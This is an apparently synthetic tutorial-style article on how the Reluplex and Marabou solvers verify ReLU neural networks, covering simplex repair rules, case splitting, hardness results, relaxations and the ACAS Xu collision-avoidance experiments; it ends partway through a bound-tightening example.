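# Reluplex, Marabou and simplex-based SMT solving for ReLU networks

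## What do these solvers decide, and on what do they build?

Reluplex and Marabou are programs that verify neural networks. Given a network and a property that its outputs should have for every input in some region, each program either proves the property or returns an input that breaks it. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced Reluplex at Stanford University in the paper *Reluplex*. Its successor, Marabou, remains in use, and the workshop tutorial *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026) teaches newcomers to run it. Both programs extend the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to networks that are only piecewise linear.

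Testing cannot provide this kind of proof, because a region of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many points. Engineers tested an aircraft collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that even that many cannot rule out faults in a network that replaces the system's lookup table.

### Networks and queries

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function. In a ReLU network that function is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), so a hidden layer with weight matrix W and bias vector B turns the previous layer's values V into ReLU(WV + B), component by component. The output layer usually has no ReLU. Each ReLU has two phases: active, where the output equals the input, and inactive, where the output is zero. Once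 the phase of every ReLU is known, the network is a linear function.

The solvers keep two variables per ReLU, one for the weighted sum going in (suffix b) and one for the value coming out (suffix f). A network with one input x, two hidden ReLUs and one output shows the notation:

- v21b = x and v21f = ReLU(v21b)
- v22b = −x and v22f = ReLU(v22b)
- v31 = v21f + v22f

The output is |x|. (Katz and colleagues, from whom the example comes, call it the identity, which these equations give only for x ≥ 0.)

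A verification query consists of a network, constraints on its inputs, and constraints on its outputs that describe a violation of the property. If the property is "every input satisfying φ gives an output satisfying ψ", the query is whether some x satisfies φ(x) while N(x), the network's output, fails ψ. The query describes a violation because a solver searches for one assignment of values, and a claim about all inputs is true exactly when no exception exists. The answer sat means that a violating input exists, and the solver returns it, so anyone can check it by running the network. The answer unsat means that no such input exists, so the property holds. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the same convention in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, where the rules state that a specification file defines counterexamples.

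To check whether the small network's output v31 stays below 0.5 for inputs x between 0 and 1, a user can pose the query 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and 0.5 ≤ v31 ≤ 1. This query is sat, for instance at x = 0.5. If the output constraint were v31 ≥ 2 instead, the query would be unsat. A verifier is complete if, given enough time and exact arithmetic, it answers sat or unsat for every query it supports.

### Simplex as a feasibility test

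Most people learn simplex as an optimisation method with two stages. The first finds any point that meets all the constraints, and the second moves from there to the best one. The first stage is enough to decide whether such a point exists, as the blog post *Using the simplex algorithm for SMT solving* explains.

The solver begins by turning each constraint into an equation and a bound. For 2p + 3q ≤ 7, it introduces a new variable b, records b = 2p + 3q, and gives b the upper bound 7. The equations form the rows of the tableau. The variable alone on the left of each row is basic, and all others are non-basic. The solver also keeps a current value for every variable, starting at 0. These initial values satisfy every equation but may violate some bounds, and the solver then fixes the violations while keeping the equations true. It uses four rules, in which T(i, j) is the coefficient of the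 non-basic variable xj in the row of the basic variable xi.

- Update: if a non-basic xj lies outside its bounds, shift it by some δ that brings it inside. Every basic xi moves by δ · T(i, j), so the equations still hold.
- Pivot: the solver cannot shift a basic variable directly. If xi is too low, it looks for a non-basic xj with slack, meaning that T(i, j) > 0 and xj is below its upper bound, or T(i, j) < 0 and xj is above its lower bound. It solves the row for xj and substitutes the result into the other rows. Now xi is non-basic and Update can move it. If xi is too high, the signs of the coefficients reverse.
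- Failure: if a basic variable is out of bounds and no non-basic variable in its row has slack, the answer is unsat.
- Success: if every variable lies within its bounds, the answer is sat.

Failure is a sound conclusion because, in its row, xi is a sum whose terms are all already at their most helpful bounds, so no permitted values could bring it any closer. The procedure could in principle cycle, but known rules for choosing which variables to swap, usually Bland's rule, prevent that. Simplex takes exponential time in the worst case, although linear programming has polynomial-time algorithms. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) notes that simplex is often faster in practice.

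The query on the small network shows the rules at work. Writing v11 for the input x, the tableau is

- a1 = −v11 + v21b
- a2 = v11 + v22b
- a3 = −v21f − v22f + v31

where a1, a2 and a3 all have lower and upper bound 0, which forces the network's linear equations to hold. With everything at 0, v31 is too low. Update raises it to 0.5, and a3 rises to 0.5 with it, above its upper bound. In the row of a3, v21f has slack, since its coefficient is −1 and it has no upper bound. Pivot rewrites the row as v21f = −v22f + v31 − a3. A second Update returns a3 to 0 and thereby lifts v21f to 0.5. Every variable is now within its bounds, and plain simplex would stop with Success.

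### What a ReLU breaks

That answer would be useless because v21f is 0.5 when it should be 0. The input is still 0, so v21b is 0, and ReLU(0) = 0. The tableau has no constraint linking v21b to v21f, and no set of linear constraints could express ReLU exactly. The solutions of linear constraints form a convex set, which contains the midpoint of any two of its points. The graph of ReLU contains (−1, 0) and (1, 1) but not their midpoint, (0, 0.5).

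But each phase is linear on its own: b ≥ 0 and f = b when the ReLU is active, and b ≤ 0 and f = 0 when it is inactive. A ReLU is therefore an "or" between two groups of linear constraints. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers are designed for formulas that combine "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic.

Most SMT solvers follow a design called DPLL(T). A Boolean search engine treats each arithmetic constraint as an opaque true-or-false atom, decides which atoms to make true, derives the consequences, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. A theory solver, here simplex, checks whether the constraints chosen so far can all be satisfied at once. If they cannot, the engine must try another combination. In a variant called splitting on demand, which Reluplex uses, the theory solver can also return a case split to the engine, such as "this ReLU is active, or it is inactive".

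The naive way to use such a solver is to decide every phase first and run simplex on whatever remains. The small network gives four linear problems for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and 0.5 ≤ v31 ≤ 1:

| First ReLU (v21) | Second ReLU (v22) | What the phases imply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x = 0, v31 = 0 | infeasible |
| active | inactive | x ≥ 0, v31 = x | feasible, e.g. x = 0.5 |
| inactive | active | x ≤ 0, v31 = −x | infeasible, as only x = 0 remains |
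| inactive | inactive | x = 0, v31 = 0 | infeasible |

With n ReLUs there are up to 2^n such problems, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 ReLUs, and an unsat answer requires every one of them to be unsatisfiable. Katz and colleagues tried four general SMT solvers on eight simple, satisfiable queries over networks of that size, with a four-hour limit. CVC4 and Z3 solved none, while Yices and MathSat solved two each. Katz and colleagues attributed the failures to the solvers' lack of direct support for ReLUs and to their slow exact arithmetic, so the number of cases is only part of the explanation.

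The figure 2^n overstates the count when a network has few inputs, because many phase combinations contradict one another. In the table, only two of the four combinations cover more than the single point x = 0. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) cites the general bound that, with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most w ReLUs each, the number of linear regions grows no faster than w^(hd). Five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs give 50^30, or roughly 10^51, ignoring constants. This is about forty orders of magnitude smaller than 2^300, but still too many to enumerate. Reluplex avoids the enumeration by letting ReLU constraints be violated temporarily, repairing them as simplex repairs violated bounds, and splitting only on those that are hard to repair.

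### How hard the problem is

No such strategy is likely to be fast on every network. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding a query is NP-complete, meaning that a sat answer has a certificate checkable in polynomial time, and that every other problem with that property can be translated into this one. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and few people expect that one exists.

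The translation starts from 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of clauses with three literals each, where a literal is a Boolean variable or its negation. Each variable becomes a network input x that is 0 or 1, and its negation is 1 − x. For a clause whose literals have values q1, q2 and q3, the network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3), which is 1 if at least one literal is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the clause outputs, and the query requires the sum to equal the number of clauses. A violating input then exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

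But network inputs are real numbers, so the proof has to force them to be near 0 or 1, and the original proof failed to do this. It computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a small ε and requires the result to lie between 0 and ε, but x = 1/2 gives 0 and so passes. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out this error and noted that a follow-up paper by Katz's group had fixed it. They also found a gap in the other half of the argument that the follow-up had left open. The original proof used the violating input itself as the certificate, without showing that some violating input has a reasonably short description. Sälzer and Lange instead used the list of phases, which reduces the problem to a linear program that can be solved in polynomial time. With both repairs, the theorem holds.

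The same paper shows that the problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. It becomes polynomial if a constant caps the number of ReLUs, so the growth in difficulty comes from the ReLUs, and a solver can reduce it by deducing a ReLU's phase with little computation. Proving that a property holds is the complementary problem, which *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows is coNP-hard, also for one hidden layer and one output. A sat answer comes with an input that can be checked by running the network once, but an unsat answer has no short certificate in general, unless NP equals coNP.

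NP-completeness describes the worst case. The hard networks in the proofs encode logic problems, and a network trained to fly an aircraft or read digits need not resemble them. When Katz and colleagues checked properties of their 300-ReLU networks, the deepest chain of nested splits averaged between 21 and 69 for the properties on which Reluplex reached an answer.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that adding a little noise to finely tuned weights is not guaranteed to make a hard network easy to verify, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently. Without such algorithms, no complete verifier has polynomial expected running time on every network, even after independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2^−11 (about 0.0005) is added to every weight and bias. The paper explicitly does not claim that typical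 trained networks are hard, so evidence on that question has to come from benchmarks.

### Relaxation, MILP, and branch and bound

Between ignoring a ReLU and splitting on it lies a third option, which is to replace it with linear constraints that are slightly too generous. Suppose the input x of a ReLU has lower bound l < 0 and upper bound u > 0, so that neither phase is excluded. Ehlers encloses its output y with three inequalities:

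- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

The linear constraints that replace a ReLU with input between l < 0 and u > 0 describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This triangle is a convex relaxation of the ReLU, the smallest convex region that contains its graph between l and u. If the relaxed query has no solution, neither does the original, and the solver can answer unsat without splitting any ReLU into cases. A solution of the relaxed query may not solve the original, because it may lie off the ReLU's graph. For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|. With x between −1 and 1, the relaxation caps the output at (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1, which is the true maximum, but at x = 0 it allows any output from 0 to 1, where the network gives only 0. The area of the triangle is −lu/2, so narrower bounds make the relaxation more precise, and if l or u reaches 0 the ReLU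 is linear. Bound propagation, which computes bounds layer by layer from the input region, obtains l and u with the least computation.

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) can express the same problem exactly. A MILP is a set of linear constraints, usually with a linear objective, in which some variables must take integer values. To encode a ReLU, one adds a variable z that is 0 or 1, a variable s ≥ 0, and the constraints x = y − s, y ≥ 0, y ≤ u(1 − z) and s ≤ −lz. Setting z = 0 forces s = 0 and makes the ReLU active, while setting z = 1 forces y = 0 and makes it inactive. If z can be any value between 0 and 1, the constraints on x and y reduce exactly to Ehlers's triangle.

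Branch and bound is the standard way to solve MILPs. For each subproblem, the solver computes a bound on the best result any solution could reach, typically using a relaxation. If the bound settles the subproblem, the solver discards it. Otherwise the solver splits the subproblem in two and repeats the process on each part. It can split by setting z to 0 in one part and to 1 in the other, which for a ReLU is a case split. Many verifiers that don't use a MILP solver also use branch and bound. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2025, combines it with bound propagation on graphics processors.

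### The ACAS Xu networks

Much of the evidence on these solvers comes from one family of 45 small neural networks built for ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of an airborne collision-avoidance system. The system's developers had stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about running it on certified avionics hardware, so they explored replacing the table with networks that take up less than 3 MB. Katz and colleagues used this early prototype as their case study.

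Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading relative to one's own aircraft, and the speeds of both aircraft. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Every network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. The five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen, which is easy to misread when turning a property into a query.

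One property of the benchmark is that the score for clear of conflict should be at most 1500 when the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and much slower than one's own aircraft. To find a violation, the solver keeps the input constraints and looks for a score above 1500. Another property is that the network never advises clear of conflict when the intruder is straight ahead and closing. A violation means that clear of conflict has the lowest score, so four inequalities must hold together. A third property is that the network always advises "strong right" when a near intruder approaches from the left. This is violated if any of the four other advisories has a lower score. The violation is therefore an "or" of four cases, and a solver that accepts only conjunctions needs four queries.

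These networks are tiny, with about 13,000 parameters each, but ACAS Xu was still in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2025. The competition's extended track included an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

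## How does Reluplex solve a query without first fixing every ReLU?

On the small network, plain simplex stopped with v21b = 0 and v21f = 0.5, although ReLU(0) is 0. Reluplex continues from that point. It temporarily allows a ReLU's output variable not to match its input and corrects the mismatch later, much as simplex does with a variable outside its bounds.

Reluplex can solve a query without first fixing every ReLU because it represents each ReLU neuron with a pair of variables. The backward-facing variable, vb, appears only in the equations that connect the neuron to the previous layer, and the forward-facing variable, vf, appears only in those that lead to the next layer. The tableau therefore stays linear, and Reluplex keeps a separate list of the pairs. The bound vf ≥ 0 is the only part of the ReLU constraint that appears in the linear part.

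### The added rules

Reluplex keeps the simplex rules for pivots, updates and failure. Katz and colleagues add four rules and replace Success with a stricter version. A ReLU pair (vb, vf) is broken if vf differs from max(0, vb).

- Update_b: if a pair is broken, vb is non-basic and vf is at least 0, set vb to the value of vf. A negative vf rules this out because no input to a ReLU produces a negative output.
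- Update_f: if a pair is broken and vf is non-basic, set vf to max(0, vb).
- PivotForRelu: if a variable of a pair is basic, swap it with any non-basic variable that has a non-zero coefficient in its row. This changes no values, but it makes the variable non-basic so that Update_b or Update_f can move it. An ordinary simplex pivot requires slack, and this one does not.
- ReluSplit: if vb has a negative lower bound and a positive upper bound, replace the current problem by two. One has the lower bound of vb raised to 0 (active), and the other has the upper bound lowered to 0 (inactive).
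- ReluSuccess: if every variable is within its bounds and no pair is broken, answer sat.

The 2017 ReluSplit rule omits equations needed to enforce the ReLU after a split. If the active problem only has the new bound vb ≥ 0, simplex can still choose vb = 0 and vf = 0.5, which still violates the ReLU. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) includes the missing equations, vf = vb for the active case and vf = 0 for the inactive case. With them, a split ReLU is purely linear and cannot be violated again.

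### A run without a split

The query on the small network requires 0 ≤ v11 ≤ 1, 0.5 ≤ v31 ≤ 1 and a1 = a2 = a3 = 0. The table shows every variable after each step. The first two steps repeat those of plain simplex.

| Step | v11 | v21b | v21f | v22b | v22f | v31 | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1. Update v31 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
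| 2. Pivot a3 with v21f, update a3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Update_b on v21b | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Pivot a1 with v11, update a1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5. Pivot a2 with v22b, update a2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After step 2 all the bounds hold, but the first ReLU constraint is violated. Update_f does not apply because the pivot made v21f basic. v21b is still non-basic, so Update_b can raise it to 0.5, which satisfies the ReLU constraint. However, a1 = −v11 + v21b also rises to 0.5, which violates its bound.

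Simplex now takes over again. In the row of a1, v11 has slack, since its coefficient is −1 and it is below its upper bound of 1. The pivot produces these rows:

- v11 = v21b − a1
- a2 = v21b + v22b − a1
- v21f = −v22f + v31 − a3

Returning a1 to 0 raises both the input v11 and a2 to 0.5, because a1 has coefficient −1 in both rows. A last pivot rewrites the row of a2 as v22b = −v21b + a1 + a2, and returning a2 to 0 lowers v22b to −0.5. The second ReLU constraint still holds, since ReLU(−0.5) is 0 and v22f is already 0. ReluSuccess applies, and the solver returns the input 0.5.

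The solver made the repair by working backwards from the query's required output of at least 0.5, adjusting the hidden layer and then the input to match. It never had to choose a phase for either ReLU.

### When repair goes round in circles

A different pivot in step 4 could have led to an endless loop. In the row a1 = −v11 + v21b, both v11 and v21b have slack. If the solver had pivoted a1 with v21b instead, returning a1 to 0 would have returned v21b to 0 as well and broken the ReLU again. Both variables of the pair would then be basic, so neither Update_b nor Update_f would apply and the solver would need PivotForRelu. Swapping v21b with v11 would lead to the same solution as before, but swapping v21b with a1 would undo the bad pivot, and the solver could then repeat the same repair and bad pivot forever.

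The variable-selection rules that keep simplex from cycling only guarantee that each round of simplex ends. They do not prevent this loop, which runs through several rounds with a ReLU repair between them. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) also notes that the repair process may not converge.

Katz and colleagues therefore set the order of the solver's steps and limit how often it repairs each ReLU. The solver repairs a broken ReLU only after the simplex rules have brought every variable within its bounds. If the repair pushes a variable out of bounds, the solver goes back to simplex. For each ReLU, it counts how often it has applied Update_b, Update_f or PivotForRelu, and it splits the ReLU when the count reaches 5, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. In the loop above, the split happens at the third Update_b, because the two PivotForRelu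 steps in between also count.

This limit ensures that the search ends. Each round of simplex takes finitely many steps, and a ReLU can be repaired at most five times before the solver splits it, after which it needs no more repairs. With n ReLUs, each branch of the search has at most 5n repairs and n splits, and there are at most 2^n branches. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so a branch has at most 1,500 repairs and 300 splits. In the worst case, the solver still tries every combination of phases. The limit only delays splitting, in the hope that most ReLUs will never reach it. With a limit of zero, the solver would decide every phase first, as the naive method does.

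This order can also let the solver answer unsat early. Whenever simplex runs, it solves the query without the unsplit ReLU constraints. If this easier problem has no solution, the solver can abandon the branch, because no choice of phases for the remaining ReLUs would make it satisfiable. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* identifies this step with the bounding step of branch and bound, where dropping constraints gives a convex relaxation. The relaxation is loose because, if only vf ≥ 0 remains of a ReLU, its output can be any non-negative number, whereas Ehlers's triangle relaxation also bounds it from above.

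The small network shows how little such a relaxation can prove. Suppose the query asks for an output between 2 and 3, which is impossible for inputs between 0 and 1. With the ReLUs left out, simplex can simply set v21f to 2 and leave the input at 0. Repairs cannot succeed, so the solver eventually splits the first ReLU, and in both branches it must then split the second. This leaves the same four phase combinations as in the naive method. None of them allows an output above 1, so Failure applies in all four and the answer is unsat. (The solver could have avoided both splits by deducing from the input range that v21b is never negative and v22b never positive.)

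Katz and colleagues also describe a shortcut for finding sat answers. If the lower bound of vb is only slightly below 0, the solver can raise it to 0 and treat the ReLU as active. If the upper bound of vf is only slightly above 0, the solver can lower it to 0 and treat the ReLU as inactive. Any solution of the narrowed problem also solves the original one. If the narrowed problem has no solution, the original may still have one in the small range the solver excluded, so this shortcut cannot establish unsat.

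### Why the answers are correct in exact arithmetic

A solver is sound if its answers are always right. Katz and colleagues prove that Reluplex is sound by analyzing the tree of problems that its splits create. The answer is sat if ReluSuccess applies at at least one leaf, and unsat if every leaf ends in failure.

When ReluSuccess applies, the current values satisfy every constraint of the query, so the sat answer is correct. Pivots replace the equations with equivalent ones, and updates keep them true, so the current values always satisfy the original equations. Bounds only become narrower, so values within the current bounds are also within the original ones.

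To show that an unsat answer is correct, suppose the query has a solution. Pivots and updates cannot exclude it, because they leave the set of solutions unchanged. A split creates one problem with vb at least 0 and another with vb at most 0, and the solution satisfies at least one of them. Failure cannot apply to a problem that has a solution, because it applies, as in plain simplex, only when no permitted values could bring some variable within its bounds. A satisfiable query therefore always has at least one leaf that does not end in failure.

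Completeness means that every query has some finite sequence of rule applications that ends in sat or unsat. The proof uses the naive strategy of splitting every ReLU and then running simplex with Bland's rule on each resulting problem. It relies on the equation vf = vb in the active case, because without that equation a solution of the linear problem could still violate a ReLU. Since the proof shows only that the naive strategy terminates, the argument about the repair limit is still needed for the practical one.

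Both proofs assume exact arithmetic, because they depend on every equation holding exactly and every comparison between a value and its bound being correct.

### Rounding errors

The Reluplex program uses double-precision floating point, which rounds every result. SMT solvers normally use exact arithmetic, storing each number as a fraction, but the numerators and denominators can grow large. A query on a large network can take millions of pivots, each of which multiplies and divides such fractions. Katz and colleagues chose floating point because they estimated that exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower.

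Small errors can then build up in the tableau from one pivot to the next. A standard precaution is to avoid pivots that divide by a very small number, since these magnify existing errors. Katz and colleagues added a regular check. After every 5,000 pivots, the program takes the original tableau, which contains no accumulated error, and computes what each of its basic variables ought to be, given the current values of the others. It then adds up the differences from the values it has stored:

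error = Σi |α(xi) − Σj T0(i, j) · α(xj)|

Here α(x) is the stored value of x, T0 is the original tableau, i runs over its basic variables and j over its non-basic ones. In the final state of the worked example, the original rows give a1 = −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, a2 = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and a3 = −0.5 − 0 + 0.5 = 0. These all equal the stored values, so the error is 0.

If the error exceeds 10^−6, the program rebuilds the tableau by starting from the original one and pivoting directly to the current set of basic variables. This usually takes far fewer pivots than the search did, so less rounding error builds up. Most of the 2017 experiments needed at most two rebuilds.

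According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, tracking round-off errors this way ensures that the results are sound. Katz and colleagues say only that it increases confidence in the results, without guaranteeing soundness. Their caution seems right, because the check measures the error in the current values, while an unsat answer depends on the signs and sizes of the coefficients when the Failure rule applies. Between two checks, a coefficient that should be zero but is computed as slightly nonzero could change that answer.

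The risk falls mainly on unsat answers, since running the network would expose a wrong sat answer. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) starts from this difference. Katz and colleagues had already named two possible remedies in 2017: replaying the floating-point solution in exact arithmetic and producing proofs that a separate program can check.

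### The 2017 comparison with other solvers

The prototype combined a modified version of GLPK (an open-source linear programming solver) with an engine for the ReLU rules and a small SMT core that managed the splits. Katz and colleagues ran it on the same eight queries as the four SMT solvers, and also tested Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver that handles MILPs. The queries concern two arbitrarily chosen ACAS Xu networks, and each checks whether a particular output can reach a given constant. The table gives times in seconds, with a dash where a solver reached the four-hour limit.

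| Solver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Z3 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Yices | 1 | 37 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| MathSat | 2,040 | 9,780 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Gurobi | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 93 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Reluplex solved all eight queries in a little over two minutes in total. Gurobi was faster on the three it solved. According to its logs, it solved those without splitting into cases and ran out of time on the other five, which required splitting.

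The gap shows little more than that Reluplex could find violating inputs in 300-ReLU networks where these solvers, used in this way, mostly could not. All eight queries are satisfiable, so the comparison does not test proving that a property holds, which is harder and more valuable. The experiment also does not separate the effect of handling ReLUs directly from the effect of using floating point.

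Gurobi also uses floating point, but its encoding makes the comparison doubtful for a different reason. Katz and colleagues encoded each ReLU for Gurobi with a very large constant M instead of the ReLU's actual bounds l and u, which the MILP encoding given earlier uses. When the solver allows fractional values for the binary variables, a very large M leaves the ReLU's output almost unlimited, so the relaxation can prove very little before splitting begins. A fair test of MILP would have used the tightest bounds available, and later MILP results reversed this comparison.

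### Ten properties of ACAS Xu

The main experiment tested ten properties, four on many networks and six on one network each. The times and splits in each row of the table are totals over all the networks in that row.

| Property | Answers | Hours | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: clear-of-conflict score at most 1500 | 41 unsat, 4 timeouts | 109.6 (unsat only) | 1,522,384 |
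| 2. Same situation: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 1 unsat | 0.1 | 88,388 |
| | 35 sat | 22.9 | 284,515 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and closing: never clear of conflict | 42 unsat | 7.8 | 52,080 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly than one's own aircraft: never clear of conflict | 42 unsat | 3.5 | 23,940 |
| 5. Near intruder from the left: strong right | 1 unsat | 5.4 | 58,914 |
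| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 unsat | 50.1 | 548,496 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 timeout | – | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": clear of conflict or weak left | 1 sat | 11.1 | 116,697 |
| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": strong left | 1 unsat | 27.7 | 227,002 |
| 10. Far-away intruder, on another network: clear of conflict | 1 unsat | 5.5 | 88,520 |

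Reluplex proved the property in 130 of the 171 network-property pairs, found violations in 36 and timed out on 5. This was a large step, because earlier dedicated tools had only handled very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. But Reluplex was still slow, as the answers took about 244 hours in total and proving property 6 on one network took more than two days.

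Running time largely followed the number of splits. A split took 0.2 to 0.6 seconds on average in every row except the one for the single network that satisfied property 2, where it took about five milliseconds. A typical network needed about 1,200 splits for property 3 and 37,000 for property 1. Both numbers are far smaller than 2^300, but the runs still took minutes for property 3 and hours for property 1.

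The range of inputs also affects solving time. Property 7, which timed out, lets the intruder be up to 60,760 feet away, in any direction and on any heading. Properties 3 and 4 confine it to a narrow cone straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, and took an average of 11 and 5 minutes per network. But a small range doesn't guarantee a quick result. Property 5 took more than five hours, even though it places the intruder 250 to 400 feet away and on nearly a single heading.

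Of the two properties with violations, the developers decided that property 2 was too strict and that the networks were behaving acceptably. The networks tend strongly to repeat the previous advisory, so after an earlier turn they may favour another turn even when the intruder is far away. For property 8, the counterexample was a real fault, an input for which the network did not match the lookup table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown such a discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

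### Robustness around a point

The last experiments tested local robustness, which does not depend on knowledge of aircraft. A network is locally robust at an input x, for a distance δ, if it gives the same advisory for every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most δ. A violation is an input within this distance for which another advisory has the lowest score. Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary points, with five values of δ. The table gives the answers and the times in seconds.

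| Point | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.075 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sat, 135 | sat, 239 | sat, 24 | unsat, 609 | unsat, 57 |
| 2 | unsat, 5,880 | unsat, 1,167 | unsat, 285 | unsat, 57 | unsat, 5 |
| 3 | unsat, 863 | unsat, 436 | unsat, 99 | unsat, 53 | unsat, 1 |
| 4 | sat, 2 | sat, 977 | sat, 1,168 | unsat, 656 | unsat, 7 |
| 5 | unsat, 14,560 | unsat, 4,344 | unsat, 1,331 | unsat, 221 | unsat, 6 |

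Points 2, 3 and 5 are robust at every distance tested. At points 1 and 4, the largest safe δ lies between 0.025 and 0.05, and a binary search with further queries could narrow this range to any desired precision. Proof time rises steeply with the size of the box. At point 5, it went from 6 seconds to four hours as δ grew tenfold. In a follow-up paper, *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues explain that in a small box the solver can establish that many ReLUs never change phase, which leaves fewer to split.

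The follow-up also tested a stricter kind of robustness, in which no output score may change by ε or more within the box. With δ fixed at 0.018, most queries took between 400 and 1,500 seconds on one machine. At point 1, however, the solver found a violation in 5 seconds for ε = 0.01, needed two hours to find one for ε = 0.02, and took more than ten hours to prove there was none for ε = 0.03. The two slow queries lie on either side of the ε at which the answer changes. A violation by a wide margin is easy to find, and at the other points a larger ε usually made the proof quicker.

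Local robustness covers only the neighbourhoods someone has chosen to test. Global robustness requires that any two inputs within δ of each other, anywhere in a large region, receive similar scores. Katz and colleagues express this as a query over two side-by-side copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs. The larger region also leaves more of them unfixed. In 2017 their implementation could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred neurons, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen.

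## How do deduced bounds remove case splits?

A ReLU whose input cannot be negative always outputs that input, and one whose input cannot be positive always outputs zero. In either case the solver can treat the ReLU as a linear equation without splitting. This is why small boxes gave quick proofs in the robustness tests. The solver needs tight lower and upper bounds on the input of every ReLU, and computing them must take less time than the splits they avoid.

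### Bounds from the rows of the tableau

Reluplex takes its bounds from the equations that simplex already keeps. The row of a basic variable xi makes it a sum of terms T(i, j) · xj, and each xj has bounds l(xj) and u(xj). The sum is smallest when every term is at its smallest. That means using the lower bound of xj if its coefficient is positive and the upper bound if it is negative:

- new l(xi) = Σ T(i, j) · l(xj) over all j with T(i, j) > 0, plus Σ T(i, j) · u(xj) over all j with T(i, j) < 0
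- new u(xi) = the same expression with l and u exchanged

The solver adopts a new bound only if it is tighter than the old one. The rule doesn't depend on the current values of the variables, so the solver can apply it at any point. Each new bound can lead to others.

Katz and colleagues then use the bounds to fix each ReLU's phase where possible. If the lower bound of vb or vf is above 0, the ReLU is active in every remaining solution. If the upper bound of vb is below 0, it is inactive. If any variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, the current branch has no solution and the solver can abandon it immediately.

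Simplex programs often tighten bounds sparingly, because the work takes time. In Reluplex it is worth the time, because the search never has to split a ReLU that the bounds have fixed. After every pivot, the 2017 prototype tightened the bounds of the variable that had just become basic, and once every few thousand pivots it went through all the rows. Katz and colleagues often observed that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs fixed all the others. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so 10% is 30, which fits the average nesting depths of 21 to 69 in their experiments. Thirty ReLUs have about a billion phase combinations, compared with 2 × 10^90 for all 300. The 10% figure was observed during the runs rather than measured in a controlled comparison with tightening switched off.

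### One query, refuted in three ways

Take the small network again, now with inputs from −1 to 1, and ask whether v31 can reach 1.5. The output is |x|, so the answer is unsat. Solved for the variables of interest, the rows are

- v21b = v11 + a1
- v22b = −v11 + a2
- v31 = v21f + v22f + a3

with a1, a2 and a3 all equal to 0. Interval arithmetic works forward from the input. Both v21b and v22b lie between −1 and 1, so v21f and v22f lie between 0 and 1, and v31 is at most 2. This doesn't rule out 1.5. The bound is loose because v21f is 1 only when x = 1, and v22f is 1 only when x = −1, but interval arithmetic forgets that both depend on the same x.

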